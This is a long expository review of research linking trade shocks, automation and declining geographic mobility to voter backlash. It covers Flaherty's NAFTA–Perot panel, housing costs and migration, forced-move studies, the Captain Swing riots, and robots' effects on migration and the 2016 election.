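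In exposed zones, the family incomes of immobile people stayed flat between 1992 and 1996 while those of mobile people rose, leaving a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation in the hardest-hit places. Immobile people's estimated risk of unemployment rose steeply with exposure, but that estimate comes from only 116 observations and is very uncertain. In the most exposed zones, about 80% of immobile people wanted new limits on imports, compared with 10% of mobile people.

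### How firm the Perot result is

The sample is small. Of the 757 people who entered the panel in 1992, 160 had dropped out by 1996 for unknown reasons. Another 139 had moved and answered a shorter telephone questionnaire, so there is less information about the mobile people the study needed to observe. The main comparison uses 323 observations, and a person interviewed twice can account for two of them. Flaherty plots the distribution of exposure but does not report how many panel members lived in the hardest-hit zones.

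His estimate for immobile voters is clearly above zero but imprecise. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure multiplied their odds of choosing Perot over staying at home by about 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.3 to 5.1. The theory also predicts a weaker effect for mobile voters. The estimated difference between the two groups is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% interval just includes zero.

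Interviewing the same people twice should let researchers compare each voter with their earlier self, which removes the influence of fixed traits. This version of the test has only 44 usable observations, from 18 commuting zones, and finds no clear effect in either direction. The equivalent test against the main parties, with 82 observations, even suggests that exposure turned immobile voters away from Perot. Both samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

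Respondents also rated Perot from 0 to 100, which gives about 1,160 usable observations. For each standard deviation of exposure, immobile people's ratings rose about 5 points from their own earlier ratings, while mobile people's did not. The rise is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the groups is again significant only at 10%. This is probably the best individual-level evidence in the study, although it measures how much people liked Perot rather than whether they voted for him.

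The most informative input to the mobility score was how long someone had lived in their present home. Anyone who has lived in the same house for more than five years cannot have changed commuting zone in the past five, so this input partly reveals the outcome being predicted. The 84% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the score identifies who could move in future. The score does, however, predict which panel members later changed address.

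The scores are also higher than people's actual chances of moving. Half of the people in the training sample had moved, compared with 15% of Americans, so if the program is otherwise accurate, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about a 41% chance of having moved. Flaherty found that exposure stopped affecting support for Perot only above a score of about 0.8, so people with a moderate chance of moving also reacted to NAFTA.

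Less mobile people also differ from mobile people in other ways. Owning a home lowers the mobility score by 0.20, and being 17 years older than average lowers it by 0.15. The main model controls for education, party, sex, race and industry, but not for age or home ownership. Adding these two as ordinary controls would not be enough, because older people may react more strongly to local decline whether or not they could move, and homeowners may be angry because their house has lost value. To separate these explanations from mobility, Flaherty would have had to test whether the effect of exposure also varied with age and home ownership.

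He replaced the score with the number of years people had lived at their address, and controlled for age. NAFTA had no clear effect on people who had moved in within about three years, and its largest effect was on those who had stayed around 20 years. Beyond 30 years the effect vanished or reversed, which does not fit a simple story in which longer residence produces more protest.

### Places that people left

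The 2022 study is a working paper, and Flaherty's later research relies more on county results, which give him much larger samples. In his dissertation, *The Economic Geography of Globalization Politics*, NAFTA exposure raised Perot's share of a county's vote by an average of 1.7 percentage points and Donald Trump's share in 2016 by 1.4. These effects are much smaller than the 30-point figure, partly because a county average includes everyone who did not react. Trump gained from NAFTA exposure only in regions where few people had moved away.

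Flaherty's 2025 conference paper, *Does Internal Migration Increase Democratic Resilience to Economic Shocks?*, uses tax records to track yearly migration between counties. The places that NAFTA had pushed towards Perot also swung to Trump 20 years later, but the effect faded quickly where many people had left. Wages and unemployment recovered faster there too. Flaherty attributes the difference in migration mainly to housing costs.

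In the 2022 study, voters who could leave were calm because they expected to do well elsewhere, whereas in the 2025 paper, which uses different data, the people who remained were calm because fewer workers were competing for the remaining jobs. If the second explanation is right, one person's departure can reduce the anger of a neighbour who will never move. This is hard to distinguish from a composition effect in county results, because Perot and Trump would also have lost votes where their likely supporters had left.

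### Jobs that resemble few others

Bisbee and Rosendorff (2024), in *Anti-Globalization Sentiment*, studied a kind of immobility closer to the occupational sort: how few of the jobs within reach resemble the one a worker has now. They describe each occupation by six scores, for features such as analysis, routine manual work and physical effort. The distance between occupations j and k is

d_jk = √ Σ (t_j − t_k)², summed over the six scores,

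where t_j and t_k are the two occupations' scores on each feature. Their example is a fence erector in Pennsylvania. Her job is 0.22 away from structural steel work, 0.41 from laying terrazzo floors and 0.85 from software engineering. A larger distance means more retraining.

They then average her distance to every other job in a state, giving more weight to common jobs. Mississippi has many jobs like hers, and Washington, DC has few. Next they average the state figures, weighting each state by the share of Pennsylvania's job changers who go there. In 2000, 85% found their new job in Pennsylvania. If the average distance were 0.72 there and 0.76 in the states where the other 15% went, her score would be 0.85 × 0.72 + 0.15 × 0.76 = 0.726. They repeat the calculation for industries and average the two results.

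The data on attitudes came from the General Social Survey, which questioned about 37,000 Americans between 1993 and 2018. About a fifth worked in industries that competed with Chinese imports. Working in one of these industries lowered support for NAFTA by about 3%, and by around 10 percentage points among people in more immobile jobs. Among the most immobile workers, those in exposed industries were more hostile to trade by almost half a standard deviation, or about one point on an index from −5 to 5, and more hostile to immigration by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Views of international organisations did not depend on immobility.

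Workers with rare skills felt slightly more secure than others when their industries faced no Chinese competition, presumably because employers could not easily replace them. When imports threatened their industry, having rare skills became a disadvantage. The most immobile exposed workers scored almost three quarters of a standard deviation higher on insecurity than equally immobile workers without exposure.

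In the supplement to an earlier version of their paper, Bisbee and Rosendorff tested the state and industry parts of their measure separately. The state part strengthened the link between exposure and hostility to globalisation by 0.081 (standard error 0.019). The industry part strengthened it by 0.021 (standard error 0.033), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They infer that moving between places is harder for workers than changing industry.

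That does not make geography more important than occupation, because both parts start from the same differences between occupations. Most people look for work in their own state, so the state part largely measures whether nearby jobs suit their skills and does not measure whether they could relocate.

Flaherty finds that the shock to a voter's commuting zone matters and that the shock to the voter's own industry does not. But Bisbee and Rosendorff find a clear pattern using workers' own industries, which almost disappears when they use commuting zones. The studies also cover different shocks, periods and outcomes: Flaherty studies votes after NAFTA, while Bisbee and Rosendorff study opinions during two decades of Chinese imports. It is therefore unclear whether restricted mobility makes voters react to their own risk or to the decline of the town around them.

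Both findings could also reflect who remains in an industry. The General Social Survey interviewed these people only once, so if workers who were relaxed about trade left the furniture industry early, imports would appear to have changed the views of those who stayed. Bisbee and Rosendorff regard this as the main threat to their conclusions. They found no link between import exposure and migration between counties, but this is only a partial check because workers can leave an industry without moving. Their data also omit unemployed people, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

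### Lost status or lost income

Some political scientists doubt that economic loss drives these votes at all. Diana Mutz argued in 2018 that white Americans and other traditionally high-status groups felt threatened by population change, which explained more of the shift to the right than the loss of factory jobs. Bisbee and Rosendorff also cite research by John Sides, Michael Tesler and Lynn Vavreck, who found little sign that people hurt by trade had moved to Trump in the industrial Midwest in 2016. Measures of racism and hostility to foreigners predicted the shift much better.

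If the backlash came from a sense of lost status rather than from trade, mobility might matter much less, because helping people find work in another city would not restore the status they feel they have lost.

Flaherty answers with placebo tests, which look for an effect where his theory predicts none. He reasons that if immobile voters in exposed zones had turned to Perot for cultural reasons, their views on immigration and race should also have changed. Exposure did not make either group more opposed to immigration or change how warmly they rated Hispanic, white or Black people. The estimated change in warmth towards Hispanic people was −0.3 points out of 100 for each standard deviation of exposure, with an interval from about −3 to +2, so a large shift is unlikely.

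Immobile people in exposed zones did, however, become less warm towards gay people and more likely to call themselves religious and to pray often. Flaherty suggests that they turned to their churches for help and picked up the churches' views. He doubts that this explains the vote, because Perot supported abortion rights and the right of gay people to serve in the military.

Bisbee and Rosendorff's findings complicate this defence. Immobile workers whose industries faced Chinese imports were more hostile to immigrants, and they were more likely to say that American ancestry matters and that the government spends too much on helping immigrants. In Flaherty's test, such hostility counts as evidence of a cultural cause, but Bisbee and Rosendorff attribute it to economic insecurity. If they are right, a study that controls for attitudes to immigrants may remove part of the effect of imports and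 so understate the importance of economic losses. They do not establish how insecurity leads to hostility. It may create hostility, or it may bring out views that people already held, perhaps because politicians blame foreigners for lost jobs.

The difference may also lie in the campaigns. Perot talked mainly about the economics of trade, while Trump combined trade with immigration, so Flaherty accepts that his results may understate the role of culture in later elections.

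The two accounts can be compatible, because fear of losing status can be one way that losing a livelihood affects politics. Autor and colleagues suggest that voters facing a trade shock may compete for shrinking public money along racial lines or identify more strongly with their own group, and that politicians may exploit either response. Their election results are consistent with all of these explanations, and they do not claim to distinguish among them. Bisbee and Rosendorff's index of status insecurity, which includes where people rank themselves in society, also rises among immobile workers who face import competition.

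Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern after NAFTA. The move away from the Democrats was larger among white voters, especially men and people without degrees, and among social conservatives. Among respondents they followed from 1992 to 1994, those who favoured protection from imports were more likely to move towards the Republicans, and this shift was also larger among white people and social conservatives. Voters' existing beliefs therefore affected how much the trade deal changed their party support.

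## Why Americans move less than they did, and what moving is worth

In Flaherty's estimates, the voters least likely to move reacted most strongly to NAFTA. The United States probably has more such voters now than it did then, because Americans have been moving less often for decades. How much this matters depends on why they move less and what they would have gained by moving.

### How far migration has fallen

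According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States Mover Rate at a New Record Low* (2017), 20.2% of Americans moved house in the year to 1948 and 11.2% in the year to 2016. Most moves are short and leave people within reach of the same employers, so moves between counties and states are a better guide to whether workers escape a local slump. In 1947–48, 6.4% of the population (9.0 million people) changed county, including 3.1% (4.4 million) who changed state, according to the Census Bureau table *Annual Geographical Mobility Rates, By Type of Movement*. The University of Arizona (2026) reported that a little over 7 million people changed state in 2024, which is about 2.1% of the population.

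The 1948 and 2024 figures come from different Census surveys. The newer survey seems to find more movers, since it recorded 13.7% for 2019, while the older one had already fallen to 11.2% by 2016. The true decline is therefore probably larger than the difference between the 1948 and 2024 figures. Schneider (2025) reported in *Changing face of America revealed by Census Bureau* that the share moving house on the newer survey fell to 11% in 2024.

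The decline may have paused. Household moves rose by 12.1% to 12.3 million in the 2025 edition of the older survey, the highest number since 2019, according to CRE Daily's *Household Moves Surge To Highest Level Since 2019*. New couples and new households accounted for the biggest gains, and moves for retirement rose by 57.8%, so the increase does not seem to come from workers following jobs. Jia and colleagues found that moves for work accounted for most of the fall in moves between states over the previous two decades.

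Displaced workers seem to have changed their behaviour too. Jia and colleagues describe research by Foote and others, who found that before 2007 counties generally adjusted to a mass layoff by losing residents, while after 2007 people were more likely to stay and stop looking for work. Foschi and colleagues found no decline in how strongly migration responds to a change in employment, so this shift may not be general.

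### Rents, mortgages and rules

The best-known explanation is the cost of housing in rich cities. Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag argued in 2017 that strict land-use rules there limit building, so higher demand raises rents instead of adding homes. Low-paid workers spend a larger share of their income on housing, so they stop coming while graduates still arrive. As evidence, Ganong and Shoag showed that poorer states used to catch up with richer ones, and that this slowed much more in states with tight rules.

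Higher housing costs can cancel the gain from moving to a better-paid place, especially for low-paid workers. In 2024 the median American rent with utilities was $1,487 a month. Homeowners with a mortgage paid a median of $2,035 a month nationally and $3,001 in California, 47% more. If rents differ by the same proportion, a tenant who moves from a typical place to California pays about $8,500 more a year. Suppose pay there is 20% higher. Before tax, a cleaner on $30,000 would earn $6,000 more but end up $2,500 worse off, and would need a 28% raise to break even. A lawyer on $120,000 would earn $24,000 more and end up $15,500 better off, or $7,000 better off if her rent rose by twice as much.

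Direct tests of the housing explanation have produced conflicting results. Jia and colleagues cite one study in which new jobs attracted as many people to cities where building was difficult as to other cities. Another found that job changes and interstate moves had not fallen more in states with stricter building rules. Such tests are difficult because cities with strict rules tend to be where people most want to live. Plantinga and colleagues found that people moved more to expensive places in the raw data. When they isolated the differences in cost that came from the make-up of the local population, high costs deterred people from moving.

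Migration has also fallen because people in expensive places no longer leave in response to high prices as they did in earlier decades. A cleaner who already lives in San Francisco and stays despite the rent contributes to the decline as much as one who never arrives. Olney and Thompson (2024), in *The Determinants of Declining Internal Migration*, used tax records to follow moves between every pair of commuting zones over 23 years. Migrants had become more responsive to high pay elsewhere, which on its own would have raised migration. Housing more than offset this, chiefly because people had become less likely to leave when prices were high.

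Some of those who stay are homeowners who would lose a low mortgage rate by moving. American mortgages usually have fixed rates, so owners who borrowed before interest rates rose in 2022 still pay the lower rate. Axios' *Where people moved to (and from) in 2025* (2025) described high housing costs as keeping many people in place and cited a Realtor.com estimate that moving would raise the median monthly payment by 73%. For someone paying $1,500 a month, that is about $13,000 a year. Ferreira and colleagues found in 2010 that each extra $1,000 a year in mortgage costs reduced moves by about 10%. That estimate may not hold for an increase as large as $13,000, but the effect is probably large.

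But mortgage lock-in cannot explain most of the long decline, which began decades before 2022 and includes people without mortgages. The share of renters who moved each year fell from 35.2% in 1988 to 21.7% in 2017, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Overall Mover Rate Remains at an All-time Low* (2017). Lock-in may not stop many people from taking distant jobs either. Owners who owe more than their house is worth face a similar penalty for selling, and they move about a third less often. Yet most studies find little or no reduction in their moves between states, presumably because a good job is worth the penalty.

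Occupational licences appear to have played a small part in the decline. The effect of non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set time and often within a set distance, is harder to assess. These clauses discourage people from changing employers, and so from moving for a new job. But a clause that covers only the local area can also push someone to leave the area.

### Ties, ageing and fewer reasons to move

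Older people move less, and the country has aged, but Jia and colleagues show that aging explains only part of the decline in moving. Almost every generation since the 1940s has been less likely than the one before to live outside its birth state at any given age. In their early twenties, people born in the 1990s were 20% less likely to live outside their birth state than people born in the 1940s. Molloy, Smith and Wozniak, in *Declining Migration Within the U.S.*, also concluded that population characteristics were not the main cause. They linked the fall in interstate moves to a fall in job changes of every kind, and thought the most likely reason was that changing employers had become less worthwhile.

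The decline in moving could be good or bad for workers. People may find a suitable employer sooner, or they may have skills that only their present employer values, which would make a layoff more costly. Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl proposed a more encouraging explanation in 2017. People used to move partly to find out whether they would like a place, and better information now lets them rule it out without moving.

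Local ties probably explain more of the decline. *Fast Locations and Slowing Labor Mobility* (Coate and Mangum, 2018) found that the decline came from places with high turnover, the growing destinations of the twentieth century. Most adults there had come from elsewhere and had few local ties. As growth slowed, a larger share of residents had grown up there. Suppose 15% of newcomers and 5% of locals leave each year. In a city split evenly between them, 10% of residents leave each year. Once locals make up 80%, only 7% do, although neither group behaves differently. In Coate and Mangum's model, growing attachment to home accounts for most of the decline that ageing does not explain.

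These ties form early and keep people near home. At age 26, about 70% of Americans still live in the commuting zone where they grew up, according to the Institute for Family Studies.

Places have become more alike in population growth, according to Coate and Mangum, but not in incomes or employment rates, which stopped converging in recent decades and by some measures moved apart. People would have less to gain by moving if places were more alike in these respects too. As it is, the operator in a declining town probably has as much to gain in a richer city as her parents' generation did, if she can pay the rent.

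Land-use rules and licences are restrictions that governments could relax. Mortgage lock-in is a financial penalty that no one designed to keep people in place. Staying near parents or ruling out a city after reading about it is a choice, although it can become expensive when the local factory closes. The fall in job changes could reflect either restrictions or choices. If most of the decline reflects choices, relaxing the rules will lead fewer people to move than the fall from 3.1% to 2.1% might suggest.

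### What people gained when they had to move

People who choose to move are often more ambitious or have better offers than those who stay, so comparing the two groups' pay does not show what someone reluctant to move would gain by moving. Economists have instead looked for events that made people move, and Jia and colleagues review several.

In 1973 a volcano erupted in Iceland's Westman Islands, and lava destroyed about 30% of the homes in the town. Nakamura and colleagues compared families who lost their homes with their neighbours. Islanders under 25 whose homes were destroyed later earned $3,000 to $3,500 a year more on average, although many of them did not leave permanently. The researchers estimated that those who left because of the lava gained about $27,000 a year. This figure is much larger because it attributes the whole gain to the people the lava caused to leave. For example,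 if the destruction made 12 more people in every 100 leave, and the 100 together earned $325,000 a year more, the 12 gained about $27,000 each. This assumes that losing a home affected earnings only by making people leave.

A small number of young movers accounted for most of the gain, probably because leaving let them enter very different occupations. For people over 25, the average effect was zero, and the estimate for those who left was slightly negative and imprecise. This evidence therefore gives a 45-year-old machine operator little reason to expect to gain from moving, although the movers' children also earned more.

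Hurricane Katrina made 30% of New Orleans residents move to another city in 2005, and about 10% were still away almost ten years later. Residents' earnings fell at first, then rose above those of comparable people in other cities. Deryugina and colleagues found that the gain was about 24% larger for households that had not returned, but those households chose to stay away, perhaps because they had found good jobs. Groen and colleagues compared neighbourhoods by damage, which residents did not choose. People from the worst-hit neighbourhoods, who were more likely to leave, ended up earning more than comparable workers elsewhere. But their lead was about two thirds as large as that of less affected residents, who benefited from rising pay in the city.

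A move can also lower the earnings of others in the household. The US military decides where its members serve, and their civilian spouses usually follow. The spouses' earnings fell by 14% in the year of a move and were still 3% lower two years later.

### Paying for the move

The Icelandic and Katrina families had to move, whereas a relocation programme helps people who want to. Kentucky offered welfare recipients up to $900 towards moving costs if they accepted a job more than 10 miles from home. Briggs and Kuhn compared welfare offices that advertised the scheme heavily with those that did not, and found that a 10% increase in advertising raised employment among recipients by about one percentage point. A third of participants crossed a county or state line. Such a small grant could work only if some people were staying because they lacked cash for the move, one of Autor and colleagues'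 explanations for why low-paid workers stay in towns hit by imports. However, Kentucky's participants already had a job offer, which laid-off workers often lack.

When married workers move, their spouses may also have to give up their jobs. In 23 states, someone who quits to follow a relocating spouse can claim unemployment benefits. Venator (2020) found that this rule substantially raised migration among married couples and improved women's earnings after the move.

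The most careful trials have tested housing vouchers, which mostly moved families within one city. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, some poor families received counselling and vouchers that they could use only in low-poverty neighbourhoods, while others received ordinary vouchers. The restricted vouchers had larger effects. In a later trial around Seattle, families with vouchers also received personal help with their search, contact with landlords and some short-term money. Many more of them moved to areas with better prospects, and they tended to stay. A cheaper scheme elsewhere that offered only light advice did not increase such moves. None of these families had to find work in an unfamiliar labour market, so the trials are better evidence of how to help people move than of what a displaced worker would earn.

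The gains to children may be larger than the gains to their parents. Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren found in 2018 that each year a child spends in a new commuting zone brings their adult earnings closer to those of children who already lived there. Gallagher and colleagues doubt that this would hold for families who do not currently move, because movers differ from non-movers even at the same income. The effect might also weaken if many families moved at once. Black families who moved to northern cities in the twentieth century initially found better pay and schooling than in the South, but Ellora Derenoncourt showed that these advantages faded after large numbers had arrived.

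### What leaving does to those who remain

When people leave a place that has lost jobs, their houses stay on the market, and Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko found in 2005 that a local slump lowers house prices more than it lowers population. If the operator's house falls in value from $120,000 to $90,000, the $30,000 loss cancels nearly four years of the $8,000 a year she could gain by moving. Lower prices help buyers and tenants, which is one reason low-skilled workers stay. Matthew Notowidigdo found that cheaper housing and higher benefit payments made low-skilled workers less likely than skilled workers to leave struggling places.

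Local tax revenue can then fall faster than population. In a made-up town, 8,000 households pay $750 a year each and 2,000 better-off households pay $2,000 each, for a total of $10 million. If the better-off households leave, the town loses 20% of its households and 40% of its revenue. Its roads and water pipes cost about as much as before, so the remaining households must pay $1,250 each or accept worse services. State and federal grants offset part of the loss, which would be smaller if poorer households left instead.

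Departures can also help those who stay by reducing competition for jobs, as seems to have happened after NAFTA. Pay also rose for people who stayed in New Orleans, but rebuilding created work there that a factory town would not have. The effect on someone who stays probably depends on whether she rents or owns her home, and on whether the people leaving compete for her job or buy what she sells.

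### Educated cities and party positions on trade

Graduates and young people are the most likely to leave when a local economy weakens, and highly educated Americans have become more concentrated in large cities. These moves change politicians' incentives as well as local economies. *Trading Places, Trading Platforms*, an article in *International Organization*, links educated people's migration to cities with a change in the parties' positions on trade.

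This could happen without a change in public opinion. Suppose a city district and a mill district each have 100,000 voters, 30% of them graduates. If 70% of graduates and 40% of other voters favour freer trade, support is 49% in both districts, and neither representative has much reason to take a strong position. Then 10,000 graduates move from the mill district to the city, and 10,000 non-graduates who can no longer afford city rents move the other way. Support rises to 52% in the city and falls to 46% in the mill district, while the overall figure stays at 49%. A party that relies on the city now has a reason to support trade agreements, and a party that relies on the mill district has a reason to oppose them.

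The voters who stayed may then find that their old party no longer represents their views on trade. If they switch parties, the local result shifts again. Migration is unlikely to be the only cause, since Choi and colleagues found that voters who favoured protection shifted away from the Democrats soon after NAFTA, wherever they lived. Politicians can also shape voters' views on trade, so the graduates' views may partly reflect the party they had already joined.

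### Moving people or bringing jobs to them

Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers argued in 2018 for creating jobs in places where many people are out of work. Their main evidence is that a rise in demand for workers increases employment more in such places. Suppose a $10 million subsidy creates 1,000 jobs. In a booming city, 150 of them might go to people who would otherwise not be working, at a cost of about $67,000 for each extra person in work. If 400 went to such people in a depressed town, the cost would be $25,000 each.

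Critics usually object that such subsidies keep people in the wrong places, but Mike Zabek argued in 2019 that the distortion may be small, because local ties keep residents there anyway and outsiders rarely want to move in. The China trade shock is less encouraging, because few of the jobs that came later went to former factory workers. New jobs can raise a town's employment without going to the people who lost work. A subsidy might do better if it were paid only for hiring local residents who were out of work.

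Helping people move has the opposite weakness, since it reaches the individuals who need help, but only if they are willing to go. Jens Ludwig and Steven Raphael have proposed a federal "Mobility Bank" that would lend workers the cost of moving and collect repayments from their later earnings. This would help someone who has a job offer but no savings, but it would do little for the rooted people in Koşar and colleagues' survey. For a worker earning $32,000, their average moving cost would be about $74,000, and a loan would not compensate her for leaving her parents.

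Building more homes in rich cities would lower the rents that deter workers like the cleaner from moving there. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti estimated that if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had the building rules of a typical American city, national output would be 3.7% higher. Glaeser and Gyourko thought this estimate too high because the model assumes that very small differences in pay can move many jobs between cities. Cheaper housing in rich cities would probably lead young workers to leave declining places faster, with the effects on house prices and taxes described above.

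There is little evidence on how votes change when people get help to move or when jobs return to where they live. NAFTA's political effect faded faster in counties that more people left. This favours helping people move, although the effect may have faded because likely protest voters had left. After 2010, jobs were returning to places exposed to Chinese imports, yet those places still leaned further towards the Republicans in 2016 than in 2000. Few former factory workers got those jobs, however, so this is a poor test of how they would vote if well-paid work came back to them.

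## Threshing machines and industrial robots: migration, unrest and votes

The evidence so far comes mainly from import shocks. When a machine replaces a worker, no foreign competitor gains the job, and the worker may blame the employer, the government or nobody. In England in 1830, farm labourers blamed threshing machines and broke them. They could not vote, so the evidence of their response comes from court records and newspapers rather than election results.

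### Winter work and the parish

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English labourers did it by hand with a flail, a hinged stick swung overhead, through the winter, when there was little other farm work. It provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). The paper cites a Canterbury landowner's account of a parish with 23 barns and no threshing machines, where threshing kept at least 15 men in work until May.

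Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and it spread faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. Horse-powered machines multiplied each worker's output by about 5, and water-powered ones by about 10. Women and boys could run them, so the men who had threshed by hand gained few new jobs. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% in parishes with machines and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment was the same in both. The winter figures probably measure the increase from summer, since the full winter rate averaged 12.8% in the same data.

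A labourer without winter work could ask for poor relief. Under the Poor Laws, each parish taxed its property to support its own poor, and people could normally claim only where they had legal "settlement", which they acquired from their father, by marriage, or by serving an apprenticeship or a full year's employment. A parish could send back a newcomer who needed help. The rules did not forbid moving, and some parishes paid relief to their own people living elsewhere. But a labourer who left for a mill town risked having no support there if the mill closed, so relief worked like the place-based benefits in the moving rule.

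Some labourers also kept a cow or a few sheep on common land. In many villages, enclosure, which turned commons into private farmland, had ended this extra source of support before the machines arrived.

### Where the riots happened

The riots began in Kent in August 1830, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties over two years. Rioters burned farm buildings and sent threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing". They also drove out overseers of the poor, who handed out relief (Conversable Economist, *The Captain Swing Riots*, 2019). In the second half of 1830, they attacked 514 threshing machines.

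Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others. After controlling for population density, farm employment, region and distance from the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 more riots; the average parish had 0.31 riots.

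That comparison could understate the effect if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where machines were adopted. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Soil type had no clear link with unrest before 1830 but a strong one afterwards. They estimate that each machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

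The second estimate is too large to take literally, because newspapers never advertised most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them. If newspapers advertised one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, whether advertised or not.

Caprettini and Voth then asked whether having other work nearby affected the link between machines and riots. They split the parishes into two halves by distance from 15 manufacturing centres, with the dividing line at about 74 kilometres. The link was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. They conclude that labourers near towns could leave and so had less need to protest, options that Hirschman called exit and voice.

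The result fits that account, but Caprettini and Voth did not observe whether labourers left. A nearby mill could also have reduced unrest in a village by forcing farmers to pay more to keep their men, which would have helped labourers who stayed. Caprettini and Voth treat the comparison as suggestive, because soil predicts machine adoption too weakly within each half of the sample to repeat the stronger test. They also lacked the data to control for discontent with the Poor Laws, so the effect of the settlement rules on the riots remains unmeasured.

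Threshing machines were also more strongly associated with riots where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Enclosure deprived families of common land where they could keep a cow, and so of something to fall back on without leaving the village.

The army suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. It is less certain whether the riots also slowed mechanization. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 draft, reports in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the published article does not repeat the claim. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck have linked the riots to the electoral reform of 1832, which would mean that protest by people without a vote had some political effect.

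### Robots and the people who did not arrive

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that work without an operator and can do various jobs, such as welding, painting or packing. American employers added about 1.5 of them for every 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2015, most heavily in car-making. In *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, Faber, Sarto and Tabellini compared the effects of robots with those of Chinese imports across 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2015. Robots were concentrated in the Midwest, while exposure to imports was higher in the Southeast and Northeast, so the overlap was small enough for the researchers to separate the two effects.

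Like the studies of Chinese imports, they used changes abroad to isolate the outside shock. They combined each zone's mix of industries in 1970 with the later spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries.

| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing employment, per decade | −1.4% | −5.4% |
| Employment outside manufacturing | Fell | Did not fall, and may have risen |
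| Growth in working-age population, per decade | −0.56 percentage points | No clear effect |
| House prices, 2000–2015 | −2.6% | No clear effect |

Both shocks removed factory jobs, but only robots clearly slowed population growth. Researchers disagree about the effect of Chinese imports on population, but here both estimates come from the same places, years and method. The table does not show which shock did more damage in total, because a standard deviation of robots and a standard deviation of imports are not shocks of the same size.

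The result for robots is also less settled than the table suggests. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who produced the best-known estimates of job losses from robots, found some signs that population fell, but their estimates were imprecise and varied with the method. Faber and his co-authors attribute the difference to their better population counts and more flexible controls. When they allowed for each zone's earlier growth, their own estimate fell by half.

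Population grew more slowly because fewer people moved in. Robots did not increase the number of people moving out, and moves to places within 300 miles fell. The researchers estimate that each robot reduced arrivals by almost four working-age people, or about 730,000 in total over two decades. They warn against taking this literally, because it extrapolates from comparisons between places to the whole country. Their other measure, the percentage change in the number of arrivals, implies a fall more than three times as large, so the estimate of four people per robot is rough.

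These four people lived elsewhere and would have moved to the town if robots had not reduced the number of jobs there. Machine operators whose lines robots replaced were no more likely to leave than before.

### Why robots did more damage outside the factory

Robots deterred newcomers because jobs also disappeared in business services, shops and construction, where firms had installed few robots. Imports did not have this effect. In areas that already specialised in services, imports were followed by more jobs outside manufacturing and more arrivals.

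Faber and his co-authors explain the difference with a model. Replacing workers removes their jobs, but it also cuts the firm's costs, so the firm can lower its prices, sell more and buy more from local suppliers such as accountants and hauliers. These gains are larger when the firm saves more. They put the saving at about 40% for moving work abroad and 23% for robots, so a task that costs $100 with local labour would cost about $60 abroad and $77 with a robot. Local workers lose $100 of pay either way, but offshoring leaves the firm about $17 more for price cuts and expansion.

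In the model, this gap in savings is enough to explain the whole difference in migration. That result depends heavily on the assumed savings of 40% and 23%, which come from outside evidence, and on the assumption that firms either automate or offshore, never both. The model also assumes that everyone has a job, so it does not cover people who stay and remain out of work.

Robots affected migration most among the people who could most easily have gone elsewhere. They reduced employment by similar percentages among people with and without some college education. But for each 1% fall in employment, the population of the more educated group fell by 0.60%, compared with 0.27% for the less educated group. Migration responded more among middle-aged people than among people aged 18 to 30, which is surprising because young people usually move most.

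Zones lost similar numbers of jobs to robots whether or not their neighbouring zones had many educated residents. But population growth fell only in zones with such neighbours, because fewer people moved in. Some of the missing jobs were probably skilled posts that newcomers from nearby would otherwise have filled.

### Why migration was not enough

Robots caused long-lasting falls in employment and wages even though migration responded. The figures above suggest that the response was too small to offset the job losses. In a zone with 10,000 adults without college education, 7,000 of them in work, a 1% cut in their employment from robots would remove 70 jobs. To keep 70% of the group in work, the zone would need 100 fewer of these adults. At the estimated rate it would have only 27 fewer, so the share in work would fall to about 69.5%. If the group responded as strongly as more educated people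 do, the zone would have 60 fewer, and the share would fall to about 69.7%.

Even the full 100 would not have restored the lost pay, because the displaced workers were still there and the robots had also reduced local jobs in shops and construction. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered house prices by about 3.5%, at a time when national prices rose by 58%, so owners had less money to put towards a move.

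### Robots and the 2016 election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared the Republican share of the two-party vote in 3,108 American counties in 2012 and 2016. The share rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county, and it rose more in counties whose commuting zones had larger increases in exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015.

Without controls, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots swung 1.3 points further towards Donald Trump than one at the 25th. The gap fell to about 0.4 points in comparisons of counties within the same state that controlled for education, race, manufacturing and Chinese imports. Predicting robot exposure from each zone's 1980 industries gave a gap of about 0.9 points. A version based on European robots gave much larger estimates, but they were too imprecise in the strictest comparison to be useful.

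Frey and his co-authors then estimated how the election would have gone with fewer robots. Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes, but Hillary Clinton would have won it if the growth in exposure to robots had been 10% smaller. With 95% less growth, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. That result depends on Pennsylvania, which she wins by only 0.01 percentage points in the calculation. The election was so close that many other influences could have decided it, and the calculation does not account for other ways an economy with fewer robots would have differed.

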